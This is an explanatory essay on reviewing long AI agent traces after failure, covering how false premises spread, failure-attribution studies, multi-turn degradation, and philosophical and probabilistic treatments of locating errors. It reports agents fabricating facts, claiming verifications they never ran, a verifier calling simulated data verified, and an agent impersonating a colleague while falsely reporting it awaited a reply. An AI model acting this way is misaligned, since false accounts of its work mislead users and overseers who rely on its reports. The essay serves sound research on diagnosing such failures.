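# Trusting AI conclusions when an error is hard to locate: reviewing a model's reasoning after the fact

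## How a wrong premise enters a long AI session and stays hidden

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it act, for example by searching the web, running code, keeping notes or sending messages to other agents. It works in steps, and the result of each step becomes part of the input to the next. A session is the agent's work from the user's request to the final answer, and it may run to dozens or hundreds of steps. The software usually records each step, including the agent's written reasoning, tool calls and messages. This record is called a trace, or a trajectory in many papers.

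A premise in a long AI session is anything that later steps take as given, such as a reading of the request, a fact from a search, an intermediate result, or an assumption. If a premise is false and no later step corrects it, the conclusion can be wrong even though each step follows sensibly from the one before. Someone who suspects this can examine the trace after the session ends, which is called post-hoc review. The review is hardest when the false premise is far from the step where the problem becomes noticeable.

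### A lodging price in a 223-step session

*LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) is a collection of 1,140 failed sessions in which human annotators located the error. The paper follows one false premise from its first appearance to the final answer. In that session, the user wanted a three-day trip for one traveller from Plattsburgh to Fort Lauderdale on a budget of $1,200. Several agents with separate roles divided the work and shared notes on a "blackboard".

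At step 72, a search returned prices for several properties but did not specify whether they were per night or for the whole stay. TravelPlanner, the benchmark the task comes from, defines its prices as nightly rates, but the lodging agent read them as totals for the two-night stay. It repeated this misreading in five notes, all written in a single output and numbered as steps 73 to 77 in the trace. Step 73 listed one apartment at "$483 for 2 nights", and step 74 listed another, Lefferts Garden, at "$317 for 2 nights".

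Later steps relied on the $317 figure. At step 83 the agent compared the candidates, recommended Lefferts Garden and calculated that $172 of the budget would remain. At step 86 the planner assigned that money to food and activities. The verifier approved the budget. When the transport changed, it checked the lodging again and kept the two-night reading. While finalising the plan, the manager agent found an arithmetic mistake in the allowance for food and activities and corrected it from $357 to $257, but did not change the lodging total. The itinerary at step 220 listed Lefferts Garden for both nights without a price, so a reader had no figure to question.

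At the nightly rate, lodging costs $634, and the flights cost $341 and $255. The total of $1,230 is over the budget even without meals or buses. A user who booked the trip based on this itinerary would be accepting an incorrect output, which is usually called overreliance.

The annotators marked step 73 as the root step, the earliest recorded step to introduce an error that causes the failure and is never repaired. The symptom is where the error becomes visible, often the final answer. In this session, the final itinerary came 147 steps after the root step.

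Engineers who work on dependable systems also distinguish between a fault, an error and a failure. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) applies the distinction to AI agents. A fault is a possible cause of an error, an error is a deviation in the system's state, and a failure is a violation of what the system was supposed to deliver. In the travel session, the fault is the agent's guess about the unit, the error is the false total in the shared notes, and the failure is a plan the user cannot afford. The distinction matters because errors do not always become failures. The $357 allowance was also an error, but the manager repaired it.

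TravelPlanner's own evaluator is an outcome check, meaning that it tests the result without looking at how the system reached it. It rejected the itinerary, but for breaches of common sense, and it never ran its budget test. People found the overspend only when they read the intermediate notes alongside the pricing rule.

### How common the pattern is

A single session cannot show whether this is typical. To find out, Wang and colleagues at Villanova University studied two public collections of failed sessions. The larger, Who&When, contains 184 failures in which teams of agents tried to answer research questions. The smaller, MAD, mixes several systems and tasks. They wrote a protocol of about four pages for turning each failure into a record with 38 fields. The annotator finds the earliest fault whose consequences reach the final failure, then records where it entered, which later steps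 reused the bad state, when the symptom appeared, whether anything in the trace contradicted the error before that, whether any agent flagged a problem, and what happened next. Every entry that names a step must point to a specific place in the trace so that a reader can check it. In a pilot on 20 traces, they found 14 points where the protocol's vocabulary did not fit the material. They revised the protocol and completed records for 95 failed sessions.

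Faults in the Who&When sessions tended to appear early, at a median of 18% of the way through. The median gap between a fault and its symptom was 67% of the session. That gap was only 5.5 steps at the median because many of the sessions were short, but the mean was 17.9 steps and the longest was 126.

In 71 of the 95 sessions, the fault first corrupted the agents' working knowledge, such as a plan, a fact sheet or a belief about what a web page showed. In 42% of the faults, an agent had adequate information but made a wrong decision. In another 26%, an agent made up a fact, claimed a lookup or verification it had never carried out, or passed a placeholder such as a dummy access key to a tool that then reported success. In 11%, an agent misread or dropped something it had observed. Some sessions went wrong before any real work began. In one group of systems, a manager agent gave its team a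 garbled or substituted version of the task, and the team answered a question the user had not asked.

Errors often stayed hidden even when the session contained evidence against them. In 68 sessions (72%), the trace contained an observation or message that contradicted the error before the symptom appeared. In 32 of those, the contradiction was already there when the error entered. The evidence went unused in 88% of these 68 sessions. In 41, it was in an agent's input, but the agent never mentioned it. In 19, an agent acknowledged it and carried on unchanged. For example, a verifier noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified. Agents acted on the evidence in only 7 sessions.

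An agent, a tool or a verifier flagged a deviation in only 29 sessions (31%), and in 14 more an agent expressed uncertainty that no other agent followed up on. The agents responded in 34 sessions, usually with a new plan or a second attempt. No response removed the bad state completely, and only four removed part of it. Typically the new plan changed the next action but kept the belief that had caused the problem, so the same loop came back in another form.

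The protocol behind that zero selects faults whose consequences reach the failure, so it would normally exclude a fault that agents had fully repaired. The study describes what happens inside sessions that fail and doesn't estimate how often agents repair their errors in general.

Another limit is that a single instance of a language model, Anthropic's Claude, annotated each trace, and Wang and colleagues have no figures on agreement between human annotators using their protocol. An annotator that knows a session failed may also find contrary evidence more obvious than it was at the time. The collections date from 2025 and contain older multi-agent systems working on questions and programming tasks in closed test environments. Some of the longer sessions also crashed. In 26 of the 58 Who&When failures from Magentic-One, a content filter at the model provider stopped the agent in charge, and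 in 25 of these the surrounding software then printed a final answer that no agent had written. Wang and colleagues found the crashes with a plain text search, so this result does not depend on Claude's judgement. Because of the crashes, an early fault may not have determined the outcome in those sessions.

Other studies support the broad pattern. Wang and colleagues cite a 2026 study of 1,794 coding-agent traces in which the first error typically came early and its symptoms much later. Zhang and colleagues used human annotators and newer models, including Kimi-K2.5 and Qwen3.5-Plus, and found a median of 48 recorded steps after the root step. More than a quarter of their sessions had over 100. These figures measure how much activity followed the error, not how far the error spread, but they show how much a reviewer may have to read.

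### What "where it went wrong" means

Failure attribution is the task of identifying the root step, and the agent responsible, from the trace of a failed session. Researchers do not all define the root step the same way. Wang and colleagues look for the earliest deviation, the first step at which the state of the session went wrong in a way that led to the failure. Who&When labels a "decisive" step, one whose correction would have avoided the failure. TraceElephant, another collection of labelled failures, marks the earliest point at which failure becomes inevitable. The coding-agent study separately marks the decisive error, the point of no recovery and the first observable sign. Zhang and colleagues look for the earliest decisive error that stays unrepaired. If one agent gives a wrong instruction and another carries it out faithfully, they treat the instruction as the root.

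The travel session shows how far apart defensible answers can be. The earliest deviation is step 73, the first note with the wrong unit. But that note concerns an apartment the agents did not choose. Correcting it alone would have left the $317 at step 74 in place, and the trace records no causal link from step 73 to step 74. Step 74 is the better answer if the question is which step's correction would have saved the session, at least as far as the budget goes. The point of no recovery comes much later, because the agents could have changed the lodging at any time before they delivered the itinerary.

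Wang and colleagues compared their own error origins with the human labels in 88 Who&When sessions. The annotating model had not used those labels. The two coincided in 40 sessions. In 37, the origin came earlier than the label, by a median of three steps, usually because the plan or fact sheet already contained the wrong assumption and the step labeled decisive only acted on it. In the remaining 11, the origin came later. In most of those, the human label pointed to a real error that the agents later repaired, while a separate fault caused the failure. Agreement was weaker in long sessions, where it would be most useful. Origin and label fell within one step of each other in 45% of the long sessions, compared with 66% of the short ones.

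People working from the same written definition can still choose different steps. The annotators for *LongRCA Bench* were 22 graduate students in computer science, who typically spent 30 to 40 minutes on a session. When two of them labelled the same session, they chose the same step in 40.3% of pairs and steps more than 20 apart in 38.1%. Experts later settled the disagreements and discarded cases they could not resolve.

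Which definition to use depends on the task. A reviewer deciding which parts of a session to distrust needs the earliest deviation, because anything after it may depend on it, while a developer looking for one repair that would have rescued the result needs the decisive step. Saying that the error is at step 74 may be correct for the developer but still leave the reviewer trusting a false note at step 73.

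### Reuse, and the loss of the source

An early error can do harm because agents usually don't go back to the original evidence each time they need it. In 74 of the 95 Villanova sessions, the agents kept the bad state and used it again. The median episode had five recorded hops between the origin and the symptom. The error commonly began as a belief in one agent's working notes, passed to another agent in a message, and ended in an action.

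Wang and colleagues use a session from a simulated software company to show how long a wrong premise can last. The task was to ask a colleague named Alex Turner, through the company chat, for the location of a code repository, then copy the repository and start a server. The agent, logged in as an administrator, renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to a different colleague, and assumed Alex had received it. For the remaining 81 turns, it reported that it was still waiting for a reply, although two observations in the trace contained evidence against this belief. The session ended after 22 minutes, and the agent had not copied the repository.

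Storage makes reuse more dangerous when it separates a claim from its source. The lodging agent wrote "$317 for 2 nights" on the blackboard, and nothing in the note showed that the agent had added "2 nights" itself. A summary can likewise keep an inference but drop the tool output behind it, so that a later step treats a guess as an observation. Ordinary software checks can confirm that nobody has altered a stored note, but as Wang and colleagues point out, an unaltered note may still be false, since its truth depends on its origin and meaning. When they judged which control would have intercepted each failure most directly, they most often chose a record of sources for stored facts, in 20 of the 95 sessions. Most of these failures were fabrications, which a rule against storing unsourced claims would have rejected. That judgement comes from reading traces, and nobody has rerun the sessions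 with such a rule in place.

*MIRAGE* (2026), a test of how personal assistants use evidence from earlier in a conversation, measures more directly how models lose track of sources. Among models released in 2025, GPT-5 stayed nearly stable as the state of the conversation changed, but Claude Haiku 4.5 got worse. Its failures increasingly involved confusion about where evidence had come from, and the benchmark's measure of that confusion rose from 5.1 to 27.0. Refusals to answer became a smaller part of the problem, which makes the failures harder to notice, because a user can see a refusal but will probably not see that a fact is credited to the wrong source.

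### Models that repeat their own mistakes

An error can survive through reuse. Old errors in a language model's context, the text it receives as input, can also make the model more likely to make new ones. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) calls this self-conditioning.

The simplest account of a long task assumes that a model gets each step right with probability *p*, independently of the other steps, and never repairs a mistake. It completes *t* steps without error with probability *p*^*t*, so its success rate falls to *s* after roughly ln(*s*) / ln(*p*) steps. A model that is right 99% of the time at each step completes about 69 steps without error in half of its attempts, and one that is right 99.9% of the time completes about 693. On the same assumptions, a session of 223 steps at 99% would be free of error only about 11% of the time.

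Sinha and colleagues used a simple task to test whether a model's error rate stays constant. The model receives a dictionary that assigns a whole number to each of a list of five-letter words. At every turn it gets a word, looks up the number and adds it to a running total. The task needs no planning or outside knowledge. All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first step. Yet for the best in this group, Qwen3-32B, answering without written reasoning, the chance of having every total correct fell below 50% within 15 turns. Accuracy on individual turns also declined as the task went on. An update counted as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong, so the decline could not come merely from carrying a wrong total forward.

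Models might become less accurate over a long session because they handle long inputs badly in general, or because of the mistakes in their own history. To separate the two causes, the researchers replaced the model's past answers with artificial ones containing a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100. With an error-free history, accuracy was still lower than at the start, which points to input length. Accuracy fell further as the share of errors rose. Very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi-K2 were almost perfect at turn 100 when the history was clean, but they too got worse when it contained errors. Sinha and colleagues suggest this happens because models produce a likely continuation of their context, and the likely continuation of a record full of mistakes includes more mistakes.

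Qwen3 models that wrote out their reasoning before each answer ("thinking" mode) did not show the effect, even when every earlier answer in the history was wrong. The researchers suggest two possible reasons. Training by reward may make a model more focused on succeeding at the task than on continuing the pattern. The set-up also removed the reasoning from previous turns, so the model approached each turn afresh. Keeping only the most recent turns in the history also helped non-thinking models, but this works only when the task does not depend on much earlier steps. Instructing models to recheck their previous totals had mixed results, partly because they made new arithmetic errors while rechecking.

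This is good evidence that thinking can stop old mistakes from causing new ones in a controlled task, but it is weaker evidence about false premises. A model that correctly adds $50 to a wrong subtotal still gets a wrong answer.

It is less certain how much of this carries over to realistic work. Sinha and colleagues read annotated failures from three agent benchmarks and looked for sessions in which the agent repeated earlier mistakes until it failed. They estimate that about 20% of failures on GAIA (research questions), 33% on WebShop (online shopping) and 48% on ALFWorld (household tasks in a text-based simulation) resemble self-conditioning. In one ALFWorld case, the agent left out of an early memory note which objects it had visited, then repeated the omission in later notes. The researchers caution that judging whether a single step is correct in such tasks is partly subjective, so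 the percentages are rough.

### Early guesses in a conversation

In many sessions, the user supplies information bit by bit. The opening request is then underspecified, meaning that it leaves out or blurs something the system needs to do the task as intended. Laban and Hayashi (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, tested what models do before the user supplies the rest.

"LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation" splits complete instructions from existing benchmarks into pieces, or "shards". One original problem asks how long a boy named Jay needs to make 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and 2 melt every 15 minutes. The sharded version opens with "How long before Jay's ready for the snowball fight?" and supplies the remaining facts over later turns. A model that answers before the melting is mentioned will probably give three hours. The right answer is five, because eight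 snowballs melt each hour, leaving a net gain of twelve. The experiment tests whether the model corrects its earlier answer once it has the missing fact.

A second language model, GPT-4o-mini, acted as the user and revealed at most one shard per turn. The experiment covered 15 models and six kinds of task, including programming, database queries, arithmetic and summaries with citations. It ran each combination of model, instruction and format ten times, producing more than 200,000 simulated conversations.

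Models performed 39% worse on average than when they got the complete instruction in a single message, and every model got worse on every task. Models kept 95.1% of their original performance when all the shards came in one message as a bulleted list, so splitting the text did not cause the drop. The two models tested with fewer turns already did worse when the information came in only two parts.

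Laban and Hayashi then divided the loss into two components, aptitude and unreliability. Aptitude is the 90th-percentile score over repeated attempts at one instruction, and unreliability is the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles. Aptitude fell by 16%, while unreliability rose by 112%. In the sharded conversations, the gap between good and bad attempts averaged about 50 points out of 100. The models could often still do the task, but whether they did so in any one attempt was largely a matter of luck, even with their randomness set to zero. A user who sees only one session can't tell whether it was a good or bad attempt.

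Early guesses are one cause, according to the analysis. Models proposed full answers too soon, filled the gaps with assumptions instead of asking the user to clarify, and then relied too heavily on their earlier answers. A follow-up experiment supports this explanation. At the end of the conversation, the simulated user restated every piece of information in one message and gave the model a last attempt. GPT-4o then scored 76.6, up from 59.1. When it received the same pieces of information in one message with no earlier conversation, it scored 90.9. Both messages contained everything the model needed, so the earlier conversation most plausibly caused the remaining gap.

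The reasoning models, OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1, lost about as much as the others. Their responses were also 33% longer on average, and Laban and Hayashi found that longer responses tend to contain more assumptions, which the model can later mistake for things the user said. This need not contradict Sinha and colleagues. In the running-total task, the words and numbers are fixed from the start, so a model that thinks afresh at each turn has all the information it needs. In a sharded conversation, the model has to separate the user's statements from its own guesses, and more thinking can add to the guesses.

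The conversations were simulated, with a cooperative user who always supplied the missing facts before the end. Laban and Hayashi expect real conversations to go worse. That is reasonable, though real users can also point out a mistaken assumption when they see it, which the simulated user did not do.

### Whether 2026 models still show these effects

They do, though it is hard to tell how large the effects are in the strongest models. *Found in Conversation* (May 2026) repeated the sharded set-up and again measured a performance drop of at least 31% in models without special training. It then trained models to respond to information given gradually as they would if they had it all at once. This recovered between 75% and 100% of the lost performance, but the smallest model did somewhat worse on single messages. The weakness therefore seems to depend a good deal on training, and developers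 can probably reduce it, though users usually cannot tell whether a developer has done so.

*ToolTurns* (November 2026) reports figures for a stronger model, using a benchmark in which agents handle an opening request and then follow-ups that depend on the dialogue so far. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 74.7% on opening requests and 68.6% on second follow-ups, a loss of 6.1 points. GPT-5.4-mini lost only 2.1 points, but it started much lower, at 57.6%. These drops are far smaller than those of 2025, but the comparison is loose because the opening requests were self-contained, so the benchmark does not test recovery from an early guess in the way the sharded conversations did. Its scoring also leaves out tool results from earlier parts of the dialogue, so the paper does not attribute the decline to dependence on the conversation.

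Stale premises remain a problem when users change their minds. *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't*, an October 2026 study of frontier models, identifies "mentioned-as-in-effect confusion," in which a model treats an instruction or detail as still in force because it appears in the conversation, although the user has dropped it. The premise was true when it entered the session and became false later, so a reviewer who looks only for the first mistaken statement could miss it.

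A later paper, *Contextual Drag* (February 2026), qualifies the claim that thinking fixes self-conditioning. It put incorrect draft solutions in the context of reasoning models and found that the models' new attempts drifted towards errors with a similar structure, even when the models were told explicitly that the draft was wrong. Fine-tuning to reduce the effect and cleaning up the context each helped, but neither fully restored the performance the models had without the draft.

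## What to believe when an error is known but its place is not

The annotators of *LongRCA Bench* knew that every session they read had failed, but they often disagreed about where it went wrong. Someone relying on an AI system can similarly see that a total doesn't match a receipt, or that one step contradicts another, without knowing which premise is false. They still have to decide how much of the work to believe. Philosophers studied versions of this problem long before AI agents existed.

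### The preface paradox

*The Paradox of the Preface* (Makinson, 1965) describes an author who believes each of the many assertions in their new book. Readers found mistakes in the author's earlier books, so the author also believes, and admits in the preface, that at least one assertion in the new book is false. These beliefs cannot all be true, because if every assertion in the book is correct, the preface is wrong. But the author has good grounds for each assertion and, from experience, for the preface too.

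One response is to deny that the author is rational. Another is to accept that a rational person can hold beliefs they know to be incompatible. Neither fully satisfied Makinson, who tentatively suggested that "rational" can describe either a single belief or a whole set. On this view, each of the author's beliefs is rational, but the set is not. The author would have to change some beliefs to make the set rational, which Makinson saw as perhaps unwelcome, and his account does not identify which ones to change.

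A common reply is to replace all-or-nothing belief with degrees of confidence. An author can be 98% confident of each assertion and fairly confident that one of them is wrong, without contradiction. But this means giving up a rule people use all the time, that someone who believes A and believes B should also believe "A and B". Without that rule, a conclusion that needs 40 premises can be doubtful even when each premise is believable.

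### Forty premises and one error

Suppose a session has 40 premises, each wrong with probability 0.02, and that whether one is wrong has no bearing on the others. The probability that all are right is

0.98^40 ≈ 0.446

so the probability that at least one is wrong is about 0.554. Now suppose the user learns that at least one is wrong, but not which. Bayes' rule gives the new probability for any single premise. If that premise is wrong, then at least one is wrong, so the chance of both is just 0.02:

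0.02 / 0.554 ≈ 0.036

The discovery raises the probability that a given premise is wrong from 2% to 3.6%.

A conclusion that rests on five of the premises needs all five to be right. Before the discovery, the probability of this was 0.98^5, or 90.4%. Afterwards, the five can be right only if the error is among the other 35:

0.98^5 × (1 − 0.98^35) / (1 − 0.98^40) ≈ 0.904 × 0.507 / 0.554 ≈ 0.827

The conclusion now has an 82.7% chance of having sound premises. The same formula shows how much the number of premises matters.

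| Premises the conclusion needs | All sound, before the discovery | All sound, after it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.0% | 96.4% |
| 5 | 90.4% | 82.7% |
| 10 | 81.7% | 67.0% |
| 20 | 66.8% | 40.0% |
| 40 | 44.6% | 0% |

In a numerical example of the preface paradox, a reviewer knows that there is an error among 40 premises but not which premise is wrong. A conclusion that needs all 40 has lost its support, although each premise is still very probably true.

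The effect of the discovery also depends on how surprising it is. In an argument with only two premises, learning that one is wrong would raise each premise's probability of being wrong from 2% to about 50%. In a session with 223 premises, an error somewhere was already 99% likely, so the user should have been doubtful from the start, and learning that there is an error changes almost nothing.

There may also be more than one error. In the 40-premise session, once the user knows that at least one premise is wrong, the probability that two or more are wrong is 34%.

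### Which premise to blame

So far every premise has been equally suspect. In practice, people usually discover an error because a particular test fails. In *Physical Theory and Experiment*, the French physicist Pierre Duhem argued that physicists never test a hypothesis alone. To make a prediction and recognise whether it has come true, they also need theories about their instruments and about how the things they measure behave. If the prediction fails, the hypothesis or at least one of these theories is wrong, but the experiment does not show which. Duhem first published this idea in 1894, according to Brenner (1990) in *Holism a century ago*.

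One of Duhem's examples is Newton's theory that light consists of tiny projectiles. The theory implied that light travels faster in water than in air, and Foucault's experiment showed that it travels more slowly. François Arago thought such a result would refute the projectile idea. Duhem argued that it refuted Newton's optics as a whole, which also contained assumptions about the forces that matter exerts on the projectiles. Physicists who wanted to keep the projectiles could have changed those assumptions instead. He compared the physicist to a doctor, who has to infer the cause of an illness from symptoms that affect the whole body, unlike a watchmaker, who can take a watch apart and examine each piece.

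The error may also be in the premises behind the test. Otto Wiener's experiment on polarised light seemed to refute a claim about the direction in which the light vibrates, but Henri Poincaré showed that physicists could keep the claim if they gave up an assumption about what the brightness of light measures. Similarly, when an AI system's answer fails an outcome check, the mistake may be in the check.

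Duhem's answer to the problem was "good sense". Logic allows a physicist to keep repairing a failing theory, but at some point this becomes unreasonable. Jean-Baptiste Biot gave up the projectile theory after Foucault's experiment, though logic did not force him to. Duhem admitted that good sense is vague and that people can disagree about it for a long time. He was not claiming that any hypothesis can be saved by changing something else, although Joy (1979), in *Pierre Duhem on the Testing of Hypotheses*, notes that some interpreters have read him that way.

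Probability makes part of this good sense explicit. The weaker a premise was before the failure, the more suspect it should be afterward. Suppose one of the 40 premises was a guess with a 20% chance of being wrong and the other 39 are as before. After learning that there is an error, the user should raise the probability that the guess is wrong to 31%, but the probability for each of the others to only 3.1%. The guess is still ten times as likely to be wrong as any other premise. This helps only if the user has some idea which premises were weak beforehand.

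### Long calculations and doubts about one's own judgement

In *Of scepticism with regard to reason*, a section of *A Treatise of Human Nature*, Hume gave two reasons for losing confidence in a piece of reasoning, the first of which is its length. The rules of arithmetic are certain, but people sometimes misapply them, so confidence in a sum should depend on how often the person has been right before and how complicated the sum is. Hume argued that since a long addition is made up of short ones, the short ones cannot be completely certain if the total is uncertain. The calculation above goes in the opposite direction, from a small doubt about each of 40 premises to a large doubt that all of them are true.

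Hume's second reason is a regress that does not depend on the number of premises. Someone who judges how probable a conclusion is should also ask how reliable that judgement is. The answer is another judgement, which may be mistaken too, and so on without end. He argued that each new doubt removes some of the original confidence until none is left. The same worry arises if a user asks an AI system to assess its answer, then to assess that assessment.

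Hume did not think anyone could live by this conclusion. He replied that nature makes people form judgements just as it makes them breathe, and that after one or two rounds of reflection the thoughts become too strained to affect belief. This explains why people keep their beliefs but does not show whether they are right to. *Scepticism with regard to Reason*, a later paper on Hume's argument, quotes the philosopher David Stove calling it "one of the worst arguments ever to impose itself on a man of genius".

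The regress has two mathematical problems. First, an endless series of losses need not add up to a total loss of confidence. If the first doubt removes one percentage point, the second half a point, the third a quarter and so on, the total never exceeds two points. Second, doubt about an estimate is not always a reason to lower it. Someone who thinks a step is equally likely to be 97% or 99% reliable should still be 98% confident in it.

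The point about length is stronger, but Hume also described a partial remedy. Merchants, he wrote, rely on the structure of their accounts as well as the accountant's skill. A mathematician becomes more confident in a proof by going over it again, and more confident still when others approve it. A long calculation can therefore deserve trust if the process is likely to catch its mistakes.

### When errors come together

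The 40-premise calculation assumed that errors are independent, but they often aren't. Finding one error is evidence that the reasoning in that session was generally poor, which makes further errors more likely.

Suppose that 90% of sessions are careful, with each premise wrong 1% of the time, and that 10% are careless, with each premise wrong 11% of the time. Within each kind of session, errors are still independent. The average error rate is the same as before:

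0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.11 = 0.02

The probability that all 40 premises are right is now 60%, up from 44.6%, because the errors are concentrated in a minority of sessions. But an error is worse news when it does appear. At least one premise is wrong in 33.1% of careful sessions and 99.1% of careless ones, so the probability that this session is careless becomes

(0.1 × 0.991) / (0.1 × 0.991 + 0.9 × 0.331) ≈ 0.25

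The user first put the probability of carelessness at 10% and should now put it at 25%. The probability that any particular premise is wrong rises from 2% to 5.0%, compared with a rise to 3.6% when errors were independent. For a conclusion that rests on five premises, the probability that all five are sound falls from 91.2% to 77.8%.

Locating an error does not necessarily restore confidence. Suppose a reviewer checks one premise at random and finds it wrong. The probability that the session is careless rises from 10% to 0.1 × 0.11 / 0.02, or 55%. Each of the other 39 premises now has a 6.5% chance of being wrong, and the chance that all 39 are correct falls from 61% to 31%. If errors were independent, each of the others would still have a 2% chance of being wrong.

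How much the reviewer checked also matters. If the reviewer checks ten premises at random and finds one error, the nine sound premises are evidence that the session was careful. The probability of carelessness is then 32%, and each unchecked premise has a 4.2% chance of being wrong. These rates are only illustrative. To estimate real ones, a user would need to know how reliable the system has been on similar tasks, and that reliability can itself be a reason to trust a result.

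Errors can also share a more specific cause, as the lodging agent's five false notes did in the travel session. Suppose that 40 premises come in eight groups of five, and that each group depends on a single reading with a 2% chance of being wrong. If the user learns that there is an error somewhere, the chance that any given reading is wrong rises to 13.4%. A conclusion that uses five premises from one group then has an 86.6% chance of having sound premises, while one that uses a premise from each of five groups has only a 35.6% chance. The user therefore needs to know which premises share a reading as well as how many premises a conclusion uses.

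### Losing support is different from being false

All these figures give the probability that a conclusion's premises are sound. A conclusion can still be true when a premise behind it is false. If the reasoning from the premises is valid, then

P(true) = P(sound) + P(unsound) × P(true if unsound)

The conclusion that rests on five premises has an 82.7% chance of being sound. If it answers a yes-or-no question and would be right half the time even with a false premise, it is about 91% likely to be true. If it is an exact figure that would almost never be right by accident, the probability stays close to 83%. For a yes-or-no conclusion that needs all 40 premises, the probability falls to 50%, which means the session no longer provides evidence for or against it.

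In the travel session, someone who only stops trusting that the lodging price covers two nights does not know what the lodging costs, so they cannot say whether the trip is within budget. To show that the plan is too expensive, they also need the premise that the prices are nightly. With a budget of $2,000, the same misreading might not have changed whether the trip was affordable.

### Keeping a record of what depends on what

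In the 1970s, AI researchers began building software that keeps track of the reasons for its beliefs. Doyle's *Truth Maintenance Systems for Problem Solving* (1977) describes a method that records a justification for each belief and uses these records to find the assumptions behind it. If the program withdraws an assumption, it can update the beliefs that depended on it without starting again.

*An Assumption-based TMS* (de Kleer, 1986) describes programs in which a problem solver draws inferences and sends each one to a truth maintenance system, with a justification that lists the statements it came from. The system marks a statement "in" if it currently has a valid justification and "out" if it does not. De Kleer warns against confusing a statement being out with believing that it is false. Doyle (1983) called "reason maintenance" a less deceptive name for truth maintenance.

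De Kleer's own system labels each statement with the assumptions that are enough to support it. In the travel session, the labels might look like this:

| Statement | Assumptions it rests on |
|---|---|
| The flights cost $596 | The flight prices are correct |
| The lodging costs $317 | The listed price covers both nights |
| Flights and lodging cost $913 | Both of the above |

If the user withdraws the assumption about the lodging price, the second and third statements lose their support and the first is unaffected. A statement can also have several sets of supporting assumptions. If the owner had separately confirmed a total of $317, the lodging cost would still be supported after the user rejected the agent's reading of the listing.

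A contradiction need not spread through the whole record. In one of de Kleer's examples, assumption A supports *b*, assumption C supports *d*, and A and C together support *e*. When *b* and *d* turn out to be incompatible, the program records A and C as a "nogood", a set of assumptions that cannot all hold, and withdraws *e*. It can still work out what follows from A or C alone. Doyle's system kept a single consistent set of beliefs, so it had to choose one assumption to give up.

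A record of dependencies narrows the list of suspect premises, though it doesn't solve Duhem's problem. In the earlier example of 40 independent premises, if the user knows that at least one of the five behind a particular result is wrong, each of those five is now 20.8% likely to be wrong, while the other 35 stay at 2%. If a second result also has a false premise, and its five premises include just one of the first five, that shared premise is now 77% likely to be wrong. Without the record, the user would not know that the two results shared a premise.

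An earlier program by de Kleer used this approach to find faults in electronic circuits. It assumed that each component was working, predicted how the circuit would behave and compared the predictions with measurements. A contradiction narrowed the fault to the components behind the failed prediction. The best next measurement was the one that would reveal the most about the assumptions still in doubt.

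### Why a trace is not enough

The trace of an AI session shows the order of the steps, but not necessarily which steps depended on which. An agent can use a note from 60 steps earlier without mentioning it, or mention a source that had no effect on its answer. Doyle's *A Glimpse of Truth Maintenance* describes a similar problem in older programs, where pieces of deductions were scattered through the code and its execution.

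An assumption in an agent's written reasoning can also look like a fact, as it did in the lodging agent's note. A truth maintenance system would not have detected the difference, because it does not interpret statements or check whether their justifications are right. If the agent had entered the note as a search result, the system would have stored it as one.

Developers could ask an agent to record the assumptions behind each claim, and some interfaces show such lists to users. But the agent will probably leave out assumptions it has not identified. Withdrawing a claim is also harder with a language model than with a truth maintenance system, because the claim can keep influencing the model as long as it stays in the context, as the *Contextual Drag* experiments showed.

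A user who doesn't know what a conclusion depends on should be less confident in it. Suppose the user knows that one of 40 independent premises is wrong, and thinks the conclusion is equally likely to rest on five of them or on 20. The probability that the conclusion's premises are all sound is then about 61%, halfway between the 82.7% and 40.0% in the table above. If checking takes little enough work, the user can trace that one conclusion back to the premises it depends on. In the travel session, the user would ask where the $317 came from, find the note at step 74, and compare it with the search result at step 72.

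## The case for judging the result and ignoring the path

A user who can check the lodging price directly does not need to trace it back to step 74. Before paying, they could enter the dates on the booking page, see that two nights cost $634, and know that the trip is over budget without reading any of the 223 steps. On this view, users should check results directly whenever they can and ignore the trace.

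The main argument for judging only the result is that many results take less work to check than to produce. Finding the prime factors of 8,051 takes some searching, but one multiplication confirms that 83 × 97 = 8,051, whether the solver used a good method, a bad one or a lucky guess. Checking only the result also avoids rejecting a correct answer because of a false premise in the trace, since a conclusion can be true even when the reasoning behind it is flawed.

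Checking only the result saves more work for some claims than for others. A user can add up a few prices to check whether an itinerary costs less than $1,200, but would have to repeat most of the search to confirm that it is the cheapest available.

### Relying on work that nobody can follow

People already accept many claims that they cannot check step by step. In *Epistemic Dependence* (1985), the philosopher John Hardwig argued that someone can have good reason to believe a claim without having the evidence for it, if they have good reason to think an expert has that evidence. One of his examples is a 99-author physics paper on the lifetime of charmed particles. No author could have justified the whole result alone. Hardwig concluded that it is sometimes more rational to defer to others than to think for oneself.

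Paul Humphreys named the same difficulty with computers "epistemic opacity" in *The Philosophical Novelty of Computer Simulation Methods* (2009). He defined a process as epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not know every element of it that matters to whether its result is justified. It is essentially opaque if the person could not know all those elements, given the kind of being they are. A 223-step trace is opaque to a user who has no time to read it, but the billions of arithmetic operations behind each step are a better candidate for essential opacity.

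Juan Durán and Nico Formanek argued in *Grounds for Trust* (2018) that opacity need not prevent justified belief. Their position, computational reliabilism, is that a person is justified in believing the result of a simulation if the simulation is a reliable process, meaning that it produces true results most of the time. The person doesn't have to know how it reached this particular result. Durán and Formanek list four sources of evidence for reliability:

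- verification and validation, which test whether the program solves its equations correctly and whether its output matches measurements of the real system
- robustness analysis, which tests whether a result survives changes to the model's assumptions
- the history of successful and unsuccessful uses of the method
- the knowledge of the experts who build and judge it.

Applied to an AI system, this means that a user can trust an answer because the system has usually been right on such tasks.

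It is unclear which tasks count as "such tasks". Earl Conee and Richard Feldman raised this problem against reliabilism in general in *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism* (1998). Every process belongs to many types, and its reliability depends on which type one picks. The travel session was a planning task, a session of more than 200 steps, and a session in which a search returned prices without a unit. A system could have an excellent record on the first type and a poor one on the last. A user can look for the narrowest type with enough past cases to estimate reliability, but often won't know beforehand which features of the task matter.

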